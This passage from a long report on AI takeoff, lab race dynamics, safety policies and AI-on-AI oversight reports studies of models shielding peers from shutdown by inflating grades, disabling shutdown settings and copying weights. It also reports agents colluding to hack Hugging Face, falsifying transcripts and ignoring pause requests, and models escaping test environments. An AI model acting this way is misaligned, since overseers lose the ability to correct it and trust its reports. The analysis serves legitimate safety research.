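| 12 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 52 |

The lag is three months throughout the table. It matters less and less if feedback is weak, but eventually becomes overwhelming if feedback is strong, as in Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag.

The lag can change if the companies differ in more than their starting dates. Suppose r is 1 and the follower has half as many chips for research. It needs two months to make each month of the leader's progress, so it reaches the leader's six-month level in month 15, and the lag has grown from three months to nine. Copying shortens the lag. A follower that can retrace the leader's steps in two-thirds of the time will catch up when the leader has made nine months of progress.

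When feedback is strong, a race stays close only if followers copy the leader very quickly. Even if the follower in the last column cuts its lag from three months to one, the leader is still about nine times ahead in month 20. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview.

Nobody knows the value of r with much confidence. Researchers estimate it from past improvements in software, but computing power and research staff grew during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The value could also fall as AI uses up the easier ideas. The model also assumes full automation, but people still do an essential part of the work, which makes the loop weaker than the model implies.

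Yudkowsky expected the explosion to begin when AI could match human researchers at AI theory. The refutations suggest that this point is not far off, since few human researchers could have found either proof. But a computer can check a proof, so a model can try millions of ideas and quickly discard the wrong ones. A company usually has to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works at that scale. Success in mathematics therefore suggests that AI can supply ideas for AI research, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can test them quickly.

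### Signs of a local takeoff

If every leading company went from 15 ECI points a year to 45, the takeoff would be faster but not local. These observations would be more specific:

- One company's lead keeps growing after its rivals release new models. OpenAI erased Fable 5.2's five-point lead within weeks. A 15-point lead, about a year of average progress, that survived two new releases from each rival would be unlike anything since GPT-4.
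- One company's models improve much faster than before while its rivals' continue at the old pace, and it hasn't gained a similar advantage in chips or staff.
- The gap between a company's private and public models widens. OpenAI's private model was about two months ahead of its public one in November. If that grew to a year at the current pace, the public rankings would no longer say much about who was ahead.
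- Rivals can't reproduce a result for many months, although they know it is possible and have comparable computing power.
- A company takes chips away from paying customers to run its own AI researchers. It would give up revenue that it needs for new data centres, so it would have to expect a great deal from the research.

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for reasons that had little to do with a takeoff, and a company might move chips to research because its customers had left. Several signs together would be much more convincing than any one alone.

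They might also come too late. In the example with r = 2, the leader is less than five times ahead after 18 months and more than fifty times ahead two months later. The ECI would register such a change too slowly, and it doesn't cover private models. An early warning would have to come from regular figures from inside the companies on how good their unreleased models are and how much of the research those models do.

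## Safety promises among rival companies and governments

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were matched closely enough for a fair test of the hope of mutual restraint. Omohundro, Hanson, and Goertzel and Pitt had all expected some benefit from rivals of similar strength, though they mostly had in mind AI systems rather than the companies that build them. A short technical report from 2013 gives reasons to expect the opposite from the companies.

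### A model in which close races are dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

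A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. If µ is large, capability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own safety level alone.

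Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.9 for the leader and 0.7 for the follower, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The follower can beat that by lowering its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it an almost 40% chance of a success worth 1. It can expect only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, so it cuts its safety, and the leader has to respond. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, because the follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and it already expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing. The leader wins at that safety level, which carries a 60% chance of disaster.

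For any lead Δ, the follower has nothing to gain from overtaking once s − Δ = s(1 − e). The leader's safety level is therefore

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety, enmity 0.5 | Leader's safety, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Two exactly equal teams take no precautions at all unless they are completely indifferent to who wins.

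The average risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. These are the chances of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
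| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Enmity between teams makes the outcome worse in every case, and so does adding teams. When capabilities are public, extra teams do harm by shrinking the leading team's average lead over the second, from 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five. Hanson expected the same narrowing but found it reassuring.

The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell how close the race is has less to gain from a small cut in safety. Knowing everyone's capability can be better or worse than knowing only one's own. With two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 4, the risk is 0% when teams know no one's capability, 8% when each knows only its own, and 23% when each knows everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, since only weak teams then cut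 safety and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

All the teams would gain from an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's expected payoff, which rises in proportion to the winner's average safety. With two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 and public capabilities, that average is one third and each team's expected payoff is one sixth. If both teams committed to full safety, each team's expected payoff would be one half. But once the race began, the trailing team would gain by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it.

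### How well the model fits

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers resembled the teams in their model that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because no one knew how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it. Benchmarks and frequent releases have since moved the leading companies much closer to the case where everyone's capability is public, except for their unreleased models. With leads of weeks or a few months, Armstrong's model would predict very little caution.

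However, the model has only one race with one winner. In practice, companies release new AI models every few months, and a company that causes harm can lose customers or face lawsuits long before anyone builds AGI. The model also assumes that every safeguard slows a company down, but some hardly do.

Results from newer models are more mixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Holding back is harder when the firms cannot see each other's capabilities. This is the opposite of the 2013 result on information, probably because a firm that slows down only while its rival does needs to see what the rival is doing. The paper also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting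 an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed, much as extra teams reduce safety in the 2013 model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour affected how safely the player chose to develop. The race was short, each player's risks fell only on that player, and these findings came from exploratory rather than preregistered analysis. If the result holds for companies, those that have just lost ground are more dangerous than the leaders.

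### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI updated its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to cover how it would respond to careless rivals. The framework addresses risks of severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards. For Critical capabilities, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

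If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in the same area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

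The clause prevents the endless downward spiral of the 2013 model, but it lets companies lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer. Suppose two companies with this clause have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a third releases a dangerous AI model with safeguards rated 3. Both careful companies may then drop to just above 3, but neither can use the other's cut as a reason to go lower.

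Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The best argument for the clause is that strict filters on OpenAI's model protect hardly anyone from misuse if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. The argument is much weaker for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore be easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

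Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from similar models that other companies have already deployed. OpenAI has to make the public acknowledgement only when it formally changes its requirements, so another company's careless release could make OpenAI's ordinary judgements more lenient without any announcement.

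### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had a stricter promise until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), like the first version of September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise was never absolute, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

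Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, splits the old promise into two parts. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other recommends what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because better models appeared before such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and now gave priority to growth and competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections required for later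 models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

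An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors once it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a comparable cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The appendix leaves open the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
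|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
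| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promised delay, though Anthropic would strongly consider a pause |

Anthropic would therefore behave rather like the leader in the 2013 model, which can take more precautions when its lead is longer. The missing promise matters because the most likely situation is a close race with at least one careless competitor. In 2026 the leading American companies were usually within about two months of each other. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all the relevant competitors before the second row applied.

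The main objection to the revision is that Anthropic withdrew a firm promise before it became hard to keep. A promise to pause matters most when pausing means falling behind, and the new policy no longer includes a promise to pause in that situation. Rivals and governments also have less reason to rely on Anthropic's next commitment. The policy's change log gives the objection some support. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that such insiders added little to the risks from the models concerned, which may be correct, but the company was judging a standard it was about to have to meet.

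Anthropic's defence is also reasonable. If one of three nearly equal companies paused, a dangerous ability would arrive only a few weeks later, so parity weakens the case for pausing alone. But every company in a close race can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The revision adds public risk reports every three to six months and outside review of some of them. These checks make it easier to see what the company is doing but can't stop it.

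Anthropic says its older policy spurred it to build filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it could do alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies added similar biological filters. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. This is Anthropic's account, and the other companies may already have had plans. Still, it suggests that rivals can raise one another's standards as well as lower them, at least when the standards cost little to meet.

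### Rivals test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more directly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some of the usual outside filters switched off. Both published their results in August.

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models in simulated situations. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which complied more readily with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

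A rival is a useful tester because it has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them. It may also exaggerate them, but some of these results were unflattering to the tester. The exercise fits the advice of Armstrong and colleagues to build trust between teams and share discoveries. But the models were already on sale, and neither company could delay or change the other's products. Such tests could restrain a rival only if they took place before release and failing them had some consequence.

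### The withdrawal of June 2026

One possible consequence is that a government forces a company to withdraw its models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives this account and adds that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

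A presidential order that month had called for a voluntary framework in which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably take a voluntary request seriously.

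No rival could have imposed this order on Anthropic. OpenAI and Google could keep selling their models during the withdrawal, so the order restrained one company without slowing the race as a whole. It was also far more effective than any promise in the companies' own policies, because Anthropic had to comply whether or not it agreed and whatever its competitors were doing.

### The White House Accord

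On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. No Chinese company signed, nor did Microsoft or Amazon.

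The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and try to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an outside auditor. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Recent failures help explain the emphasis on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models escaped test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before such incidents (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI launched products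 designed to act more independently the same day.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slower development, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The original text had no dates, but the White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The target for the board committee is less firm, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem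 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No company has promised a date by which its auditor will finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

The audits could still help with a problem in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that those measures are good, and outside auditors could supply that evidence. But under the Accord, the auditors report to each company's own board. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and unless they also share the audit results, they will know little more about each other's safety than before.

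### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The countries include France and Canada. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power. It has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it would be hard to tell whether anyone had broken it.

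Shared alerts could be the most useful part. If one company discovers that its models can escape a common type of test environment, the others can check their own within days. A company loses little by warning its rivals, and all of them benefit from avoiding a disaster that might bring strict regulation. But Google, whose models are nearly as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, could miss an alert that those two receive.

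Google and Meta signed only the White House Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. The Chinese developers did not sign the Accord, and their government did not sign the Paris Call. An American company can therefore still cite a careless competitor outside the agreement as a reason to relax its safeguards.

### Who restrained whom

The table sorts the cases by who did the restraining, what it cost and whether it held up to early December 2026.

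| Case | Who did the restraining | Cost | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic | No pause | No, replaced before the hardest requirements applied |
| Anthropic's filters against weapons, May 2025 | Anthropic | "Reasonable", according to the company | Yes |
| OpenAI's rival clause, April 2025 | OpenAI, less strictly if a rival is careless | None from the clause itself | It permits a retreat, within limits |
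| Anthropic's competitor commitments, 2026 | Anthropic, depending on its rivals | Possible delays later | They apply only to "highly capable" models |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests, 2025 | Neither, though each criticised the other | Staff time and some embarrassment | Completed, with no power over releases |
| Withdrawal of two models, June 2026 | US government | 19 days without Anthropic's best models on sale | Yes, until 1 July |
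| White House Accord, September 2026 | The companies, at the government's urging | Staff and auditors | First deadline is 31 December |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | The signatories themselves | Little so far | No deadline to test it |

Anthropic gave up more by limiting the release of Mythos Preview than companies did in most of these cases, but a shortage of computing power may have made that restraint easier. No company made another give up something valuable in any of the cases. The companies copied some of each other's safeguards and criticised each other's models, but a state imposed the only large loss that a company didn't choose.

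Hanson expected much of the enforcement to come from law. The June order partly supports him, although it was a sudden use of export controls rather than the predictable liability he had in mind. Omohundro's contracts would need more than law, since their members have to punish violators themselves. The companies have some means of doing this, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the signatories and xAI has been handing a data centre over to Anthropic. A supplier could refuse to serve a customer that ignored its auditor, but the Accord doesn't require it to, and the supplier would lose the sale.

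## Whether AI systems check other AI systems

AI models often check other models, but only where people assign them to do so. Developers use models to grade answers, review code and read other models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. No model independently polices another lab's model. The evidence is therefore narrower than Omohundro or Goertzel and Pitt would have wanted, covering how well AIs perform assigned checks and what some of them did when they interacted with other AIs unsupervised.

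Goertzel and Pitt's four conditions still make a useful test. The AIs should have roughly equal power and similar ethics, be able to inspect one another's minds, and have time to respond when one goes wrong.

### Equal ability without authority

The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close in ability, but a model can't correct another one without access to the machines the other runs on and permission to interfere. Companies don't give either to a competitor's model.

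The closest example of one company's AI checking another's was Hugging Face's use of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face used the model to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. GLM-5.2 was at least four months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a system that checks records afterwards doesn't have to be as capable as the one it is checking. But people chose the model, gave it the logs and repaired the damage.

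### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that err independently should agree a third of the time. The paper found substantially more agreement between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since some wrong answers are nearly right and good models may prefer those.

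Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity between models that also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities the models assigned. They found that models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.

A panel of more accurate models could therefore miss more errors than a panel of less accurate ones. Suppose two older models each miss 20% of bad answers, independently of each other. Together they miss 4%. Two newer models each miss only 10%, but when one misses a bad answer, the other also misses it 60% of the time, so together they miss 6%. These studies mainly concern mistakes of knowledge and reasoning, and blind spots about misconduct may not overlap to the same degree. Still, the studies support the worry that AIs similar enough to share ethics will also share flaws.

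### Protecting a peer from shutdown

A checker may also notice a fault and not report it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on office tasks that affected another model, which they called the peer. Nobody asked the models to protect the peer, and they learned about their past dealings with it only from files or stored memories.

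| Task | What the instructions required | What counted as misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's work, knowing that a low grade leads to shutdown | A failing grade | Inflating the grade |
| The same, with access to the shutdown settings | Leaving the settings alone | Disabling the shutdown |
| The same, with and without human monitoring | The same conduct in both cases | Sparing the peer more often when unmonitored |
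| Clear out a server that holds the peer's parameters | Letting the file go | Copying it to another server |

When measuring grade inflation, the researchers subtracted the rate at which a model inflated grades when no shutdown would follow, to exclude ordinary lenient marking. They also varied the peer's record in earlier games of trust, giving it a score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All eight models sometimes protected the peer, even when it had been uncooperative, but they did so more when it had been cooperative. The highest rate was 99%, which was not typical. A peer's presence also made models more protective of themselves.

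The results of experiments like these can depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind had traced earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told the magazine that its prompts never mentioned protecting a peer. That answers part of the concern, but a file describing a warm relationship with a peer, placed next to a policy that threatens that peer, is still a fairly strong hint.

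*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, repeated the experiments on five of the models. It confirmed the direction of most results but not their size. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash was more than 20 points off. With 50 runs per condition, chance alone can move a rate by up to 14 points either way. Potter's team also re-ran Gemini 3 Flash and got results that differed from its published ones, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

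The replication also tested a suggestion from the original researchers, reported by Fortune (2026), that the behaviour might be something like "AI solidarity". It replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models protected the human and the AI to a similar extent. They seem reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. That is much less worrying than loyalty to other AIs, but it is still a bad trait in a system meant to check others.

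None of this shows that a model would cover for a dangerous peer. In most of the tasks the peer only performed poorly, and in one version outputs about the colour red stood in for harmful content. The standard set-up also pairs two agents of the same family, such as two Geminis, according to the supplement to the team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*. A model might treat another company's model less favourably. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, also refused certain tasks openly on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal is far less worrying than a false grade, because the people in charge can see it and find another checker.

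Training may not remove the tendency. In a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the replication found about the same total rate of misconduct after each of three training stages. The model copied the peer's parameters less often but more often behaved differently when unmonitored, so a developer who tested only for copying would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

### A community of equals, formed by accident

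The Hugging Face attack is also the best evidence so far of what roughly equal AIs do when they find each other. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skill, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for clues about how to cheat the scoring.

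These agents came close to meeting two of Goertzel and Pitt's conditions, because they were of similar strength and shared a developer and much of their training. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the main attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused over doing unauthorised harm. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

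The agents regulated each other to some extent. They developed signals for holding, vetoing and stopping work, mainly to protect shared equipment and avoid interfering with each other. Omohundro had warned that a social contract can be stable without being good, and the agents' version helped them attack a company more efficiently.

OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and most of the agents it launched never used the board. Those that did often had impossible tasks, which gave them more reason to cheat. The results therefore don't show that nine in ten AI agents will join a crime. But a system of mutual checks has to work in these conditions, when many members face the same temptation at once.

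### Inspection and response time

Goertzel and Pitt expected correction to work better among AIs that can read each other's minds. Models can now read another model's written reasoning if its developer allows it, and this reveals a lot. After the attack, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the reasoning from earlier training. The search showed that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had both increased during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the attack. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, so the earlier versions might have caught less.

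The replication of the peer study gives similar evidence. When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions to save a peer, 99% of its transcripts showed it registering the conflict and giving a justification, so anyone reading that reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing. Records of actions are less dependable, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. This kind of inspection also mostly happens within a single company, because a developer that hides its models' reasoning from competitors also hides it from the competitors' models.

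Time was the condition that failed most clearly. An agent set up the message board on 8 July, and more than 50 agents were using it within hours. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, eleven days after the board appeared. An internal team had seen similar activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was.

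Recruitment leaves less time to respond than in the earlier example of 100 equal AIs. There, one AI had to double its power 6.6 times to match the other 99. If it persuades others to join it instead, it needs only 51 members for a majority, which takes 5.7 doublings, and each recruit leaves one fewer AI to resist it. The message board doubled more than five times in a few hours. OpenAI is now putting more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning so that it can step in sooner.

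### Cooperation of the wrong kind

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AIs into three types. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict means agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion means agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as when competing sellers fix prices.

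OpenAI's agents showed that a group can have more than one of these problems at once. They cooperated when they should have worked alone, but they also blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. A remedy for one problem can worsen another. Better communication would reduce miscoordination among AIs that guard against a dangerous one, but it would also help AIs collude.

Economists have studied collusion most closely in pricing. In simulated markets, Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. If one cut its price, the other lowered its prices too for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The algorithms had reached a contract that they enforced themselves, as Omohundro wanted, but it made customers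 pay more.

Larger numbers make such deals harder to keep. In a standard textbook model, n equal sellers share a monopoly profit π in each period. A seller that undercuts the rest takes all of π once and gets nothing afterwards. If each seller values the next period's money at a fraction δ of this period's, keeping the deal pays when

(π / n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain a deal, and ten need at least 0.9. But for AIs that interact all day, the next period may be only seconds away, so δ would be very close to 1. Even a thousand of them might easily meet the condition, provided they can see who broke the deal.

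### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would collude, defeating any balance among them. In his example, 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with people, because they could reason about each other's code and so know which promises the others would keep. People couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code.

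He thinks the same ability would ruin attempts to use one AI to check another. In his example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with staples designs a new technology, and people have an AI that wants paperclips check the design. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves the design.

Whether an AI checker colludes with the AI it checks depends a lot on how much it wants. Suppose it values the whole universe at 1, half of it at 0.5, and the reward people offer for honest work at 0.01. Ignoring punishment, it expects to gain from colluding in return for half the universe if the deal has more than a 2% chance of succeeding. An AI that could be satisfied by a modest reward would have much less reason to take the risk.

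History partly supports the objection. European powers often fought each other, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves. The rules that limited their conflicts did little to protect the people they colonised, which is a bad precedent for Hanson's hope that the laws AIs use among themselves could also protect people.

Yudkowsky's objection holds only if AIs can trust each other's promises and carry out a deal without human help. He says that verifying such promises takes more than human-level intelligence, and nobody can prove how a neural network with trillions of parameters will behave. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without any such proof, because they had similar goals. Harmful cooperation, at least among similar AIs, can therefore start long before they reach the level of intelligence his argument requires.

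The objection also depends on the assumption that none of the 20 AIs cares about people. If two of them did, they could demand something for humanity as part of the bargain, and the better the AIs were at bargaining, the more reliably the others would honour the agreement. Yudkowsky considers alignment so difficult that he doesn't expect two such allies. Much of the disagreement about many AIs is therefore about how difficult alignment is.

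His argument suggests that the mutual inspection Goertzel and Pitt wanted could also help AIs collude. An AI that can read another's mind can catch it planning a crime, but can also confirm that it would be a reliable accomplice.

### Checks and balances

*Welcome New Players*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes research on advanced technology, is much more hopeful. It compares a world of many AIs with the US Constitution, whose framers gave each official limited power and set institutions against each other instead of relying on finding good rulers. They accepted slower government in exchange for protection from tyranny. It argues that if every AI is small compared with the rest of the world, each has an interest in upholding rules that let it trade with the others. People then needn't worry so much about what the AIs want, because an AI that seeks resources can get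 them only by voluntary exchange.

This can work only if no AI becomes nearly as powerful as all the others together, and none can take by force or hacking what it could otherwise buy. Foresight Institute accepts both points and calls for far better computer security. The attack on Hugging Face shows that such security is still a long way off. People must also have something to sell. Foresight Institute appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from specialising and trading. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the gain will be enough to live on, as the decline of Britain's working horses showed.

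A critic of both Foresight Institute and Yudkowsky has pointed out another weakness in the comparison with the Constitution: checks and balances work because politicians have only a limited ability to collude, and AIs will probably have better tools for colluding. AIs might keep agreements with each other and still act towards people like a single government with no opposition. Foresight itself recognizes some of this danger, and describes an experiment in which one model passed confidential information to another in a remark that seemed harmless to people.

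Eric Drexler, whose work on AI influenced Foresight's, has suggested ways to make collusion harder. Developers can give several different systems the same problem and have a varied group of reviewers examine the answers, so that a single honest reviewer can expose a deception. They can also start each system afresh for every task and tell it only what it needs to know. The critic gave these ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

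Checks between AI systems seem worthwhile, but they depend on keeping the systems apart. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but the message board let them share notes and recruit each other. The agents also all came from one company, so they lacked the variety that Drexler calls for. AI critics from several developers would be a better test of his proposal, although the studies of shared errors suggest that even those would be less independent than they look.

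### Would many superintelligences be safer than one?

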